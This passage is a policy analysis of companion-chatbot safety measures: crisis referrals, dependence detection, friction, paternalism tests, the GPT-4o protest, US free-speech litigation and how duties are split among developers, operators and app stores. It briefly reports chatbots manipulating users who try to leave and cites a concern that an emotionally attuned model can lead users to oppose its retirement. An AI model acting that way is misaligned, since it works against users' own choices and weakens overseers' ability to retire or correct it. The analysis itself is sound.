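It is much less clear that a banner gets people to call. The best evidence comes from the Koko trial, which tested a way to persuade reluctant users. The app showed all 1,580 flagged users a list of crisis services. It also asked a randomly chosen half how likely they were to use one, and only 22% answered "very likely". Those who gave any other answer could pick their reasons for holding back from a menu and read a short reply to each. For example, people who feared that a call would bring the police learned that this happens in fewer than 1% of cases.

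Several hours later, 48.9% of the people offered the menu said they had used a crisis service, compared with 39.8% of those who saw only the list. But only 41% of the flagged users answered the follow-up. If none of those who didn't answer used a service, the rates were 20.5% and 16.1%, and the app would have had to offer the menu to about 23 people for one more to get help. One of the researchers had also co-founded Koko, which is some reason for caution. Because both groups saw the list, the trial can't show how many people would have sought help without it.

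People's reasons for being reluctant are useful for designing a referral. Of those who were reluctant, 53% just wanted to chat, 43% didn't want the police called, 31% felt their thoughts were too intense, and 14% had no phone. Of the users who saw only the list and were followed up, 14.4% had texted a crisis line and 4.6% had called a suicide hotline. People who use a text-based app may well prefer texting, so a chatbot's banner should offer both a text line and a phone line.

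Coppersmith and colleagues got a much worse result when they adapted the menu for their phone app, ResourceBot. Participants responded to it 87% of the time and rated it as easy to use, but none reported using a crisis service afterwards. Their most common reasons were that the services wouldn't help, that they wanted to handle things on their own, and that it would take too much time or effort. Most of the 74 participants had been in therapy, so they probably already knew about crisis lines. Because its threshold was low, ResourceBot also appeared to some people who weren't in immediate danger. The study suggests that the Koko result may not carry over to people who see the same offer repeatedly, but it had no control group, so it doesn't contradict that result.

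Coppersmith and colleagues cite one other trial in which a brief automated prompt increased reported use of crisis services. Cohen, Dobias and colleagues (2023) noted in *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources* that little research had examined whether young people use the hotlines that social media platforms automatically show them.

Data from chatbots are even scarcer and not encouraging. The review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* cites interviews and written accounts from adults who had used chatbots in a crisis. None reported using a crisis line, although the chatbots had referred them to one. No study has followed young users to find out what they do after a referral.

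Operators and regulators mostly measure how chatbots respond, rather than what users do next. OpenAI estimates that an update in October 2025 cut ChatGPT's undesirable responses about suicide and self-harm by 65%, and Washington requires an annual count of crisis referrals. An operator could learn more about what users do next by also recording how many press the button to call or text a crisis line, without recording what they say to it.

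### How referrals and alerts go wrong

A referral can feel like rejection. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) describes people who had come to see a chatbot as a refuge and then received a scripted message such as "I can't continue this conversation". Some found the change "arbitrary" or "unsettling" and felt they had to fight the chatbot for empathy. The paper argues that an abrupt refusal may leave a distressed person more isolated and so increase the danger it was meant to reduce. The argument is conceptual and supported by users' accounts, but the paper does not measure how often this happens.

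Repeating the referral can be just as frustrating. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who turned to chatbots in a mental-health crisis, one respondent complained that the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline". The respondent went to sleep without calling. Of all respondents, 16% said they simply went to sleep after the conversation. The researchers count this as a partial success because the immediate danger may have passed.

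Users sometimes can't get the help a chatbot suggests. In the conversations studied for *From Reliance to Overreliance*, a chatbot encouraged a woman to see a therapist, and she answered that she couldn't afford one and was beginning to hate herself. A free crisis line at least avoids the problem of cost.

These accounts are mostly about what the chatbot says. A banner beside the conversation keeps the number in view while the user continues talking, and it avoids putting a scripted message in the voice of a companion that was sympathetic a moment earlier. Nobody appears to have tested whether a banner makes users feel less rejected, but it is the more cautious design. Coppersmith and colleagues warn that people easily get used to fixed messages and ignore them, which is one reason not to set the threshold so low that the banner is always visible.

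Operators also have to decide what happens after a user declines a referral. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) provides a script for testing this. A simulated user expresses suicidal thoughts, declines the referral (for example, by saying "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you"), asks to change the subject and then sends ten messages about medieval history. The researchers ran 150 such conversations with each chatbot. An operator can use the same script to check whether its banner disappears as soon as the topic changes or keeps reappearing during the history messages. A small link that stays on the screen for the rest of the day seems better than either.

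Alerts create a different problem, because people may hide how they feel to avoid them. Coppersmith and colleagues note that participants in suicide research may under-report their thoughts, or stop answering, if they know staff will intervene. The one study they cite found mixed evidence. Koko's data suggest that some concealment happens even when the response is mild. Of the users who told the app it had misclassified them and who answered the follow-up, 41% said they had used a crisis service. Some may have done so out of curiosity, but others had probably denied a real crisis.

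A chatbot user can also learn which words trigger an alert and avoid them, or switch to a product that has no alerts. Secrecy wouldn't prevent this for long, because the first unexpected call from a friend would reveal the system. ChatGPT asks for consent in advance and warns the user before each alert. This is more honest and gives people less reason to feel betrayed, though it may still lead some of them to say less.

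### Detecting dependence

Emotional dependence rarely shows in a single message, so detecting it requires looking across many messages. *From Reliance to Overreliance* analysed 114 Character.AI and Replika conversations donated by 110 adults. Annotators looked for 14 behaviours related to overreliance, such as treating the chatbot as a genuine companion or letting it judge whether the user's feelings were justified. At least one of these behaviours appeared in 63% of the conversations, while signs of harm linked to the chatbot, such as distress or a loss of confidence, appeared in 10.5%.

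An operator that responded to every such behaviour would therefore interrupt most companion users, most of whom would show no sign of harm. The researchers recommend responding to patterns that recur and build up. That should interrupt far fewer users, because five conversations contained 61% of the user messages showing these behaviours. But a long conversation can contain more of these messages, so an operator should also consider how often they occur and whether they are becoming more frequent.

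Freely available language models did fairly well at spotting the behaviours. For 12 of the 14, at least one setup met the researchers' standard for satisfactory performance. The two exceptions were users saying that they didn't need to talk to anyone else, which occurred five times in the data, and users returning compulsively, which occurred once. Both would be important warning signs, but with so few examples, the test provides little evidence about whether a model could learn to find them.

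The results would be worse in real use because the researchers tested the models on sets in which one message in five was a real example. Suppose a detector finds 80% of the real examples in such a set and is right in 80% of its alerts. It must then wrongly flag 5% of the other messages. In the full set of conversations, about 1.4% of users' messages showed emotional dependence. At that rate, fewer than one in five of the detector's alerts would be right.

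Role-play makes detection even harder. The researchers removed 41 of the original 155 transcripts by hand because they consisted only of storytelling. A live system has to distinguish a user's own despair from a fictional character's, and users often mix the two.

### Does slowing people down help?

Dependence isn't an emergency, so an operator has time to try something gentler than an alert, such as friction. The delay screens described earlier add friction when people open an app, but an operator can also add it to every exchange with a chatbot.

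*Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) compared six ways of adding friction to a chatbot. Its 24 participants wrote short paragraphs with each version, with an ordinary chatbot, and without AI.

| Friction | What users had to do or accept | Increase in sense of ownership (5-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions only | Answer the chatbot's questions instead of getting text from it | 2.25 |
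| Long prompts | Write at least 20 words and get back about half as many | 1.92 |
| One sentence | Accept one sentence per reply | 1.38 |
| Timed reveal | Move a slider to see the reply for 15 seconds | 1.21 |
| Own answer first | Draft a reply before the chatbot gave one | 1.04 |
| Held keys | Hold down four keys to see the reply | 1.00 |

Compared with the ordinary chatbot, every version made participants feel that the writing was more their own, but also increased their workload and the time they took. Participants took an average of 3.15 minutes with the ordinary chatbot and roughly twice as long with the long-prompt version. All six took longer on average than writing without AI, which produced the strongest sense of ownership.

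Only the timed reveal and the held keys are user-side measures, since the other four change what the chatbot says. These two were also among the most obstructive. One participant called losing access to a reply before finishing it "a waste of time", and another couldn't scroll because the keys took both hands. People remembered more of what they had written with these versions than with the ordinary chatbot, but partly because the friction discouraged them from using the AI's text, as when one participant said of the timed reveal, "I just wrote it myself."

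Some people bypassed the friction. One padded prompts with strings of repeated letters to reach the minimum length, and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier replies. Chen and Gero conclude that friction works best when the extra effort goes into the task itself, and that the same friction can help at one stage and hinder at another. They suggest letting users turn it on and off.

The study didn't test vulnerable users, and its measure of success may not apply to them. Giving up on the chatbot and writing the paragraph alone is a good outcome for a student, but someone who opened the chatbot because they couldn't face calling a friend might give up and either make the call or spend the night with no support. Until someone tests friction with people who depend on a chatbot, an operator should make it optional and never put it between a user and a crisis line.

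## Deciding when limits on adults are justified

Few people object in principle to restricting a 12-year-old's use of a chatbot, but an adult who spends four hours a night talking to an AI partner can reasonably ask why anyone else should interfere. Limiting people's choices for their own good is paternalism, and philosophers and economists have developed several tests for when it is acceptable.

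### From Mill to asymmetric paternalism

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may force a competent adult to do something only to prevent harm to others. Others may argue with the adult for their own good, but not compel them. Adults usually know their own circumstances better than an official does, and people discover good ways to live partly by trying unusual ones. But Mill thought an officer could pull someone back from an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn them, because the person doesn't want to fall into the river.

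In *Harm to Self* (1986), the philosopher Joel Feinberg developed this idea into a distinction between soft and hard paternalism. Soft paternalism means stepping in when a choice is uninformed or involuntary, or for long enough to find out whether it is. Hard paternalism means overriding a choice that is both informed and voluntary. Feinberg accepted only soft paternalism. A choice can be more or less voluntary, and ignorance, manipulation, exhaustion or strong emotion can all make it less so.

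Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's *Nudge* (2008) concerns measures that predictably change what people do without forbidding anything or making any option costly. Default settings are the standard example. They are hard to object to in principle because an operator has to choose some default. A chatbot's memory, for instance, has to start either on or off.

In *Against Autonomy* (2013), Sarah Conly defends outright coercion because people make predictable mistakes in pursuing their own goals. She would ban conduct only if it conflicts with the person's own long-term goals, the ban works, its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and no milder measure would work as well. Even on this view, a lockout that users evade by opening another app is hard to defend.

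Colin Camerer and four colleagues proposed a test based on costs in *Regulation for Conservatives* (2003). They call a rule asymmetrically paternalistic if it greatly helps people who make mistakes and costs everyone else little or nothing. Leaving aside the cost of running the rule and its effect on company profits, the benefits exceed the costs when

p × B > (1 − p) × C

where p is the share of users who make the mistake, B is the benefit to each of them, and C is the cost to each of the others.

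Suppose 5% of adult users chat for longer than they would want on reflection. For a rule to do more good than harm, each of them must gain more than 19 times what each other user loses. If a break prompt takes two seconds to dismiss, the 5% need to gain only the equivalent of 38 seconds each. If a lockout takes away an hour of conversation that the others wanted, it has to be worth 19 hours to each person it helps. If better targeting meant that 30% of the people locked out were chatting for too long, the required ratio would fall from 19 to about 2.3.

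This formula gives no special weight to freedom, so a large enough benefit could justify overriding a fully voluntary choice. Feinberg's test prevents that, but it leaves out the burden on people who were choosing well. An operator should therefore apply both.

### Applying the tests to five measures

| Measure | Kind of limit on an adult | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| First notice that the chatbot is an AI | Soft paternalism at most | Some users would otherwise be mistaken |
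| Break prompt that the user can dismiss | Nudge | It helps some people stop when they would want to, and rarely bothers the rest |
| Lockout that the user can't lift | Hard, unless the user chose it or can't choose freely at the time | The use defeats the user's own goals, the lockout works, and nothing milder would |
| Age check | A burden on adults to protect children | The check prevents serious harm to minors, and no less intrusive check would do as well |
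| Removal of a companion persona | Hard, if the aim is to protect its users | The persona does serious harm that milder changes can't prevent, and losing it does less |

The notice is easily justified. The break prompt's burden on users is acceptable, but there is little evidence that it helps anyone, so an operator should show it sparingly and stop if testing finds no benefit.

The case for a lockout depends on who set it. If a user sets a one-hour limit on Sunday and reaches it at midnight on Tuesday, the lockout holds them to their own decision. An operator that imposes a limit needs a reason to think the user can't choose freely at that moment, and should lift the limit when that reason no longer applies. FIRE, a US free-speech group, describes a New York bill, S 5668, that would require certain companion chatbots to shut down for 24 hours whenever they detect a possible expression of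 self-harm. This is hard to justify even as soft paternalism, because a suicidal crisis may pass within hours, most alerts in a general-purpose product are false, and the shutdown would remove a source of comfort without providing a person to talk to instead.

An age check isn't paternalistic towards adults, because its purpose is to protect someone else. Mill's principle allows that, so the dispute is about whether the protection justifies the time and privacy adults lose. It probably does for sexual role-play. An age check is much harder to defend under New York's second law, which requires adults to prove their age before an assistant can remember that they have a nut allergy.

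Removing a persona can cause the kind of distress that the removal is meant to prevent, as it did for some users in China. An operator worried about dependence could first stop people from creating new personas, turn off notifications from existing ones and offer users a way to cut back gradually. If it still has to remove the personas, it should give more notice than the users in China had.

### The case for leaving adults alone

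Some adults value these relationships, and they know things about their own lives that a regulator doesn't. Most companion users in the Elon survey said they often or sometimes feel better after a conversation. Someone who is housebound may have no friend to call, so the realistic alternative to a chatbot may be no conversation at all. Just Security notes that China has 323 million people aged 60 or over, more than half of them "empty-nest" elderly.

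Stigma can also be mistaken for concern, because many people find it embarrassing or sad that someone would love a machine. One way to check is to compare chatbot use with a more respectable habit that takes the same amount of time. Nobody proposes a session limit for a widower who talks to his dog for two hours every evening, or for someone who reads fantasy novels until 3 a.m. Anyone who would restrict the chatbot user but not those people needs evidence that the chatbot does more harm. The evidence so far shows small average effects, some beneficial and some harmful.

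### The case for stepping in

Unlike a dog, a companion chatbot is a commercial product. Its operator can measure what keeps people talking and adjust it accordingly, and some operators earn more when people stay. If a user tries to leave and the chatbot says it will be lonely, it is working against the user's decision to stop. Feinberg's test counts manipulation as a reason to doubt that a choice is voluntary. Just Security argues that a product designed to create dependence can do harm even if it never mentions self-harm and discloses that it is a machine, and calls for US law to treat dependence as a risk at every age.

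Dependence can also weaken the argument that adults should be free to choose it. Someone who has let friendships lapse during a year of nightly conversations with a chatbot has fewer alternatives, so their preference for the chatbot is partly a result of having used it.

Many users also want help to stop. About a quarter of the young adults in Milton and colleagues' survey felt dependent on chatbots, though few of them used chatbots for company. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimated from a phone experiment that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. If chatbots are at all similar, much of their use is not what people would choose on reflection.

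These arguments support different measures. If companies manipulate users, the remedy is to stop the manipulation rather than lock out the users. If users want help, operators can let them set their own limits. Only the argument about dependence could justify imposing limits on adults who object. That argument is easy to abuse, because treating every objection from an attached user as a symptom of dependence leaves users no way to show that the attachment is worth having.

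It is fairer to ask people about their chatbot use when they are calm and not in the middle of a conversation. Someone who then says they wish they used the chatbot less has a good claim to help, including a limit that is hard to undo late at night. If they say they are happy with their use, the operator should leave them alone unless there is a risk to life. People rationalise their habits, so this test will miss some who are dependent. But regulators make mistakes too, and adults who didn't want a limit bear the consequences.

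### The GPT-4o protest

The best-known test of adult attachment came in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model, which was a change to the model rather than a user-side measure. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), people campaigning under the hashtag #keep4o described the old model as a companion or a substitute for a therapist and called its successors "cold" and "robotic". OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users. In early 2026 it announced that developers would lose access to the model that February, which led to more protests.

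Emotional attachment to the chatbot was only one reason for the protests. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts and found signs of emotional attachment in 402 of them (27%). Other users complained that they had spent a long time learning the model's quirks and building their work around it. Many objected to losing the choice itself, including one who wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

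*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) classified the demands of the campaigners, who wanted the model back and an end to interventions such as safety mechanisms and the routing of conversations to other models. The researchers counted 5,463 demands for user autonomy, such as the right to keep a chosen model or refuse a forced switch. Others wanted OpenAI to explain major changes and take responsibility for their effects.

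Campaigners saw the protest as evidence that adults knew what they valued and that a company had taken it away. One researcher cited in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* warned instead that a model tuned for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its retirement, which makes the attachment itself a safety concern. The posts don't show which view is right, because people wrote them while upset, and anyone who was relieved to lose the model had little reason to join the campaign.

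The protest shows that abruptly withdrawing a model is a poor way to protect people. OpenAI's reversal showed that a gentler option was available. But OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for paying users, and whether people pay has nothing to do with whether they benefited from the model or were at risk from it. An operator that retires a model or persona should announce the date early, keep the old version available for a while to everyone who was using it, and explain whether the reason is cost, safety or something else, so that users can judge whether they are being protected.

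### Treating adults as adults

Two months after the switch, OpenAI promised adults more freedom. Chief executive Sam Altman wrote on 14 October 2025 that restrictions meant to protect people with mental-health problems had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many users without such problems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Yet Again*. In Camerer's terms, he was saying C was too high. OpenAI would relax the restrictions in most cases and, under the principle "treat adult users like adults", let verified adults generate erotica. *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’* (Nolan, 2025) noted that the company was already under scrutiny over ChatGPT's effects on its users when it made the announcement.

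OpenAI planned to launch this "adult mode" in December 2025 but delayed it twice. After the second delay, a spokesperson said the company still believed in the principle but that "getting the experience right will take more time" (TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again*). In March 2026, OpenAI shelved the feature indefinitely after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding.

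Withholding erotic chatbot features from verified adults because of emotional attachment is hard to reconcile with the principle that being an adult is enough to get access. An age check can establish that a user is 35, but not that an erotic relationship with a chatbot will be good for them.

Still, holding back a new feature is easier to justify than removing an old one. Nobody had built a relationship around adult mode, so waiting for research disrupted no one's life. The delay does deprive adults who wanted the feature, and it becomes harder to defend if the research never appears. Trusted Contact fits the principle better because adults can accept or refuse the protection it offers.

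### Free speech as a separate objection

A measure can be good for users and still be unconstitutional in the United States. The First Amendment restricts governments, so OpenAI can impose a session limit or remove a persona without violating it. A state that orders OpenAI to do either may have to defend the order in court.

Whether a law survives a court challenge often depends on how strictly the court reviews it. The Congressional Research Service (2025) explains that courts typically apply strict scrutiny to laws that regulate speech because of its content. Such a law must be the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest, and few laws meet that standard. Rules about the time, place or manner of speech usually face intermediate scrutiny, which is easier to pass. Laws that mainly regulate conduct and burden speech only incidentally may face an even weaker test.

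It isn't settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, the law professor Mary Anne Franks points out that even if it is speech, it doesn't automatically get constitutional protection. Thayer (2026), in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, argues that chatbots are more like interactive services than public squares, so states have wide scope to require accounts, age checks and parental oversight. FIRE instead compares chatbot bills to the social media laws that courts have repeatedly blocked. Even if the output isn't protected, a rule that locks users out may burden their own speech.

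Courts have been hostile to laws that make companies display health warnings. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the health warnings in a Texas law on pornography sites but upheld the law's age checks, according to Tech Policy Press. In November 2025, a federal judge blocked a Colorado law that required social media companies to tell minors about health effects (Bloomberg Government, *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court*, 2025). Colorado has appealed.

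NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, was the plaintiff in Colorado. In its complaint against a similar Minnesota law, NetChoice (2026) argues that Minnesota can't compel private companies to deliver the state's preferred message. Grande's *Tech Group Aims To Halt Minn. Social Media Warning Mandate* (2026) reports that Minnesota's warnings would go to users of every age. NetChoice has since challenged warning laws in California (Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*) and New York. *Tech group challenges New York's social media warning law* (2026) reports that New York's warnings would appear from 1 January 2027 unless a platform reasonably determines that the user is over 17.

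AI disclosures are probably safer from legal challenge. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision on advertising, a state can require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about their services, so long as the requirement isn't unjustified or too burdensome. "This chatbot is AI" fits that description well. A statement that using it harms relationships is open to dispute, and a suggestion to take a break is advice rather than fact. The AI disclosure is therefore the easiest notice to defend in court, but it is also the one that had no detectable effect in the warning-label trial.

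In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld Texas's requirement that websites with a large share of sexually explicit material check their visitors' ages. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny and found that the law advanced important interests without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. In the majority opinion, quoted by SCOTUSblog, Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that adults "have no First Amendment right to avoid age verification".

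In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Court treated the burden on adults as a side effect of keeping minors away from material that the state may lawfully deny them. It did not hold that Texas could protect adults from themselves, although a law-review casenote, also titled *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, criticises the decision as a sign of growing judicial tolerance for state paternalism. The ruling gives good support to an age check for explicit role-play, but it doesn't settle the matter for chatbots in general, because most of what people discuss with an assistant is lawful for a 15-year-old too.

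Lower courts disagree about how far the reasoning extends. EFF, a digital rights group, overstates the case when it says that courts have found it "nearly impossible" to reconcile age checks on social media, general websites or app stores with the First Amendment. A federal judge did block Virginia's limits on minors' social media use in February 2026 (Bissell, *Court Hits Pause on Virginia's Social Media Restrictions for Minors*). But the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce its age checks and parental-consent rules while a lawsuit continued, and in June 2026 the Sixth Circuit ruled for Ohio on its social media law, a decision that Masnick and Gellis' site Techdirt attacked as a moral panic.

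In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), the Ninth Circuit considered California's limits on personalised feeds for minors. The court blocked a requirement to hide "like" counts but largely refused to block the rest, because it found the other challenges either premature or too dependent on facts that NetChoice hadn't established (Berg (2025), in *9th Circ. Declines To Block Most Of Social Media Addiction Law*). According to Crowell & Moring, the challenge to age checks was premature because California hadn't yet written the regulations. Companies can therefore bring some of these claims again.

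Broad bans on harmful design have done worse in court. In December 2025, a judge blocked an Arkansas law against features that platforms know can cause harm, because it prohibited too much protected speech (Bloomberg Law, *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech*, 2025). Other challenges are pending. Google, Meta and TikTok filed separate lawsuits in November 2026 over a California ban on "psychologically exploitative" features for children under 16 (Smalley, *Social media giants sue California to overturn law shielding kids*, 2026). NetChoice has also challenged New York's limits on personalised feeds and overnight alerts for children (*NetChoice sues to block New York's social media feed rules*, 2026).

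If courts treat chatbots like social media, a session cap should be easier to defend than most of New York's twelve barred features, because it applies whatever the conversation is about. A ban on flattery or personal opinions depends on what the chatbot says, which invites strict scrutiny. *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that an earlier draft covered only flattery that took priority over user safety, which would have been easier to defend.

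No company or trade group appears to have challenged a companion-chatbot law in court by early December 2026. The National Law Review says someone may challenge the forced-speech provisions of California's recent laws, since NetChoice and another trade association had already objected to some of the bills.

The nearest case involves xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which challenged a Minnesota law against "nudification", the use of AI to make fake nude images of people. A judge denied the company's request for urgent relief partly because it had waited almost three months to sue, which undercut its claim of irreparable harm. Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) criticises that reasoning, but an operator that hopes to block a law taking effect on 1 January should still avoid a similar delay, and it has to comply with the law until a court rules.

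## Dividing responsibility among developers, operators, app stores, parents and users

Most companion-chatbot laws place their duties on the operator. This gives a regulator one company to inspect, but another party sometimes knows the user better or can act more easily.

### What each party knows and can change

| Party | What it knows | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | How the model behaves across many products | The model and the terms for operators |
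| Operator | The conversations, the hours of use and the stated age | The interface, the account and the system prompt |
| App store or operating system | The age entered on the device and the apps installed | The age signal, the rules for downloads and device-wide limits |
| Parent | The child's real age, family events, and changes in mood or sleep | Access to the device and the settings of a linked account |
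| User | Their own thoughts, what they have hidden and which other chatbots they use | Their own use, and whom they tell |

The people who could help often lack the facts they need. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with Character.AI characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies. The *Order* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarises her allegations. Sewell's parents saw him withdraw to his bedroom and quit the basketball team. They took him to a therapist, who didn't know about the chatbot and blamed social media. They later confiscated his phone, but he found it and sent his last messages to a character. The company had the conversations but couldn't see his life outside the app.

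### Four tests for assigning a duty

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. If an age check costs $1 and a person uses ten apps that need one, ten separate checks cost $10 and may leave evidence of the person's age with ten companies. If an app store checks once and passes on the answer, the cost is closer to $1. But a cheap check that children easily defeat may cost a lot for each child it protects, so checks have to be compared by their cost per harm prevented.

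Another test is who knows about the risk. Nobody can respond to a danger they don't know about, and a company that is required to may start monitoring everyone. But if only actual knowledge counts, companies have a reason to avoid finding out. For example, a law that protects only the users whom an operator knows to be minors gives the operator a reason not to learn users' ages. The test should therefore also count what a party could easily have found out.

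Control over the design matters too. A father can't add a crisis-line button to someone else's app, however well he knows his daughter.

The last test for dividing responsibility is who profits. A company that earns money from risky use while others bear the losses has too little reason to reduce the risk. If the app store receives $1.50 of a $10 subscription, the developer $2 and the operator $6.50, the three might share the cost of any harm in roughly those proportions, but that wouldn't determine which of them should check a user's age.

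The table applies the first three tests to four tasks.

| Task | Who can do it most cheaply | Who knows most | Who controls the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking age | App store or operating system | Parent | Operator |
| Showing an AI notice | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| Responding to a crisis | Developer for detection, operator for the response | User | Operator |
| Limiting late-night use | Operating system | Parent | Operator, for its own app |

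The tests point to the same party only for the notice. For the other tasks, it usually makes sense to split the duty, so that the party with the relevant fact passes it to the party that controls the design, which then acts on it. The party that profits should generally pay for the work, even when another party is better placed to do it.

### A 15-year-old on her father's account

Suppose a 15-year-old girl uses a companion app that a company with six employees built on a model from a large developer. She downloaded it through her father's app store account, which lists an adult's age. One night she tells the chatbot she wants to die.

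Under California's SB 243, whose text AGORA reproduces, the small company is the operator because it makes the chatbot available to her. The law places no duties on the developer, the app store or the father. In December 2026, nobody has to check her age. The company doesn't know that she is a minor, so it doesn't have to give her the three-hour reminder, and it has to tell her that the companion is an AI only if a reasonable person would take it for a human. It must tell every user that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. Its crisis protocol must refer her to a crisis service, whatever her age.

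From January 2027, California's Digital Age Assurance Act will require the company to request an age signal, which will list the girl as an adult. The company can rely on that signal unless it has clear and convincing information that her age is different. If she has told her companion chatbot about her fifteenth birthday, the company arguably has that information, even if no employee has read it. A court may have to decide whether a stored message is enough. The act also generally protects an app store that passes on a wrong age in good faith.

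Once a chatbot company treats a girl as 15, SB 1119 makes it responsible for most of her protection. From July 2027, the company must show her notices, apply the default limits and respond to a crisis. Her father can loosen the limits, but he has no duty to act.

According to the statute's text on GovBuddy, the company may choose to alert a linked parent in an imminent crisis, but only if this doesn't risk serious harm to the child. When it knows the child has seriously self-harmed, it must notify a parent if practicable, and this second rule has no explicit exception for a dangerous parent. The company must also keep conversations that indicate serious self-harm, or a risk of it, for at least three years.

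The girl or her parents can sue under SB 1119 over the notices, the defaults or the crisis response. Only public prosecutors can enforce its age check, which is the step most likely to fail in this case.

The small company has to follow the developer's terms as well as the law. It rents the model through an API, a connection that carries each message to the developer's servers and returns the reply. The terms vary between developers and change often. In 2025, Google's terms for its Gemini API barred apps that under-18s were likely to use, so a company serving this girl would have breached them. Anthropic allowed apps for minors if the company added safeguards such as age verification, content filtering and monitoring. It also required consumer chatbots to disclose that they were AI.

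| Task | California law, December 2026 | California law, from July 2027 | Terms like Anthropic's in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age check | Nobody | Operating system collects the age; small company requests the signal | Small company |
| Notices | Small company, though it owes few to a user it takes for an adult | Small company | Small company |
| Crisis response | Small company | Small company, which may alert a parent | Left to the small company |
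| Monitoring | Small company, as far as its crisis protocol requires | Small company, as far as its crisis protocol requires | Small company; the developer may also scan for misuse |

The law and the terms both leave most of the work with the smallest firm in the chain, which is often expensive. Suppose a good detector of suicidal intent costs $2 million to build and 500 small companies rent the same model. If each company builds its own, the total is $1 billion, though in practice most would build a poor detector or none. If the developer builds one and each company spends $20,000 connecting it to a crisis-line banner, the total is $12 million.

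The developer could supply the detector and require operators to use it. It can't act alone, because it may not know whether the text comes from a companion app or a tool for writing novels, and it can't put a banner in another company's interface.

The terms also give the girl little protection. The developer can cut off a company that ignores them, but she isn't a party to the contract and usually can't enforce it. A company with six employees may be unable to pay a large award, and a company with little to lose has less reason to fear a lawsuit. This is a good argument for giving the developer a legal duty of its own, at least to supply a working detector.

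### When there is no operator

If the 15-year-old runs a downloadable model on her own computer, no company sees her messages, so none can notice a crisis or alert her father.

California defines an operator as anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to a user in the state. The publisher of a program that combines a model with characters and memory might qualify. A developer who publishes only the model is a less clear case, because the model needs other software to remember earlier conversations. If a user assembles that software herself, there may be no operator.

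A developer can still train the model to respond well to suicidal statements before publishing it, but users can retrain their copies, which the developer can't recall. The operating system can enforce a bedtime for the whole computer. A chat program can detect a crisis and show a helpline without sending any messages to a company. Legislators could require publishers of ready-made chat programs to include this feature, which would help the many teenagers who would never build their own. For teenagers who do, parents may be the only people able to notice a problem.

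### Should app stores or apps check age?

Meta has campaigned for laws that make app stores check ages. Apple and Google, which run the two main app stores, have resisted the broadest versions and would prefer that Meta do the work. In 2025, Utah and Texas passed laws that require app stores to verify ages and obtain a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app.

If the app store checks ages, small developers don't have to handle identity documents such as passports. But the store then has to check customers who only want a weather app, and it may send a child's age range to apps that have no use for it. The store also can't tell what happens inside an app, and its age check doesn't cover chatbots opened in a browser.

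California's age signal divides responsibility between the operating system and the app. CalChamber (2026), writing for an industry coalition, welcomed SB 1119's use of this system because it spares companies the cost of building a second one. Ambrose prefers an optional child flag, which doesn't require adults to prove their age.

California's division meets the first three tests well for most users. It fails the 15-year-old because the signal describes the account holder, who isn't the person using the tablet. To reduce this problem, app stores could ask whether a child will use a companion app before allowing the download, and require the account's password with the answer. The father knows the answer and could give it in a few seconds.

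### How courts have divided responsibility

Courts are starting to answer some questions about who is responsible. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) counted at least 75 suits against AI developers over alleged harms from chatbots.

In May 2025, the court in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. It had to assume that her allegations were true, so it didn't find that the companies had caused Sewell's death. Character Technologies had argued that its app was a service, not a product, which would have defeated the strict product liability claims. Those claims require a plaintiff to prove that a product was defective, but not that its maker was careless.

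The court treated the app as a product where the claims arose from its design rather than from ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included failing to confirm users' ages, having no way to report problems and giving characters human mannerisms. The ruling suggests that leaving out a user-side measure, such as an age check or a reporting tool, can itself be a design defect.

Garcia also sued Google, where Character Technologies' founders had previously worked. According to Futurism, Google denied creating, designing or managing the app or any component of it. The court let two theories against Google proceed:

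- The first was that Google had made a component of the app. Garcia alleged that the underlying model was first built at Google and that Google had substantially helped to integrate it by supplying specialised computing.
- The second was that Google had aided and abetted the harm. This requires actual knowledge, which the court thought Garcia could plausibly show from Google's internal research into the dangers of an earlier model.

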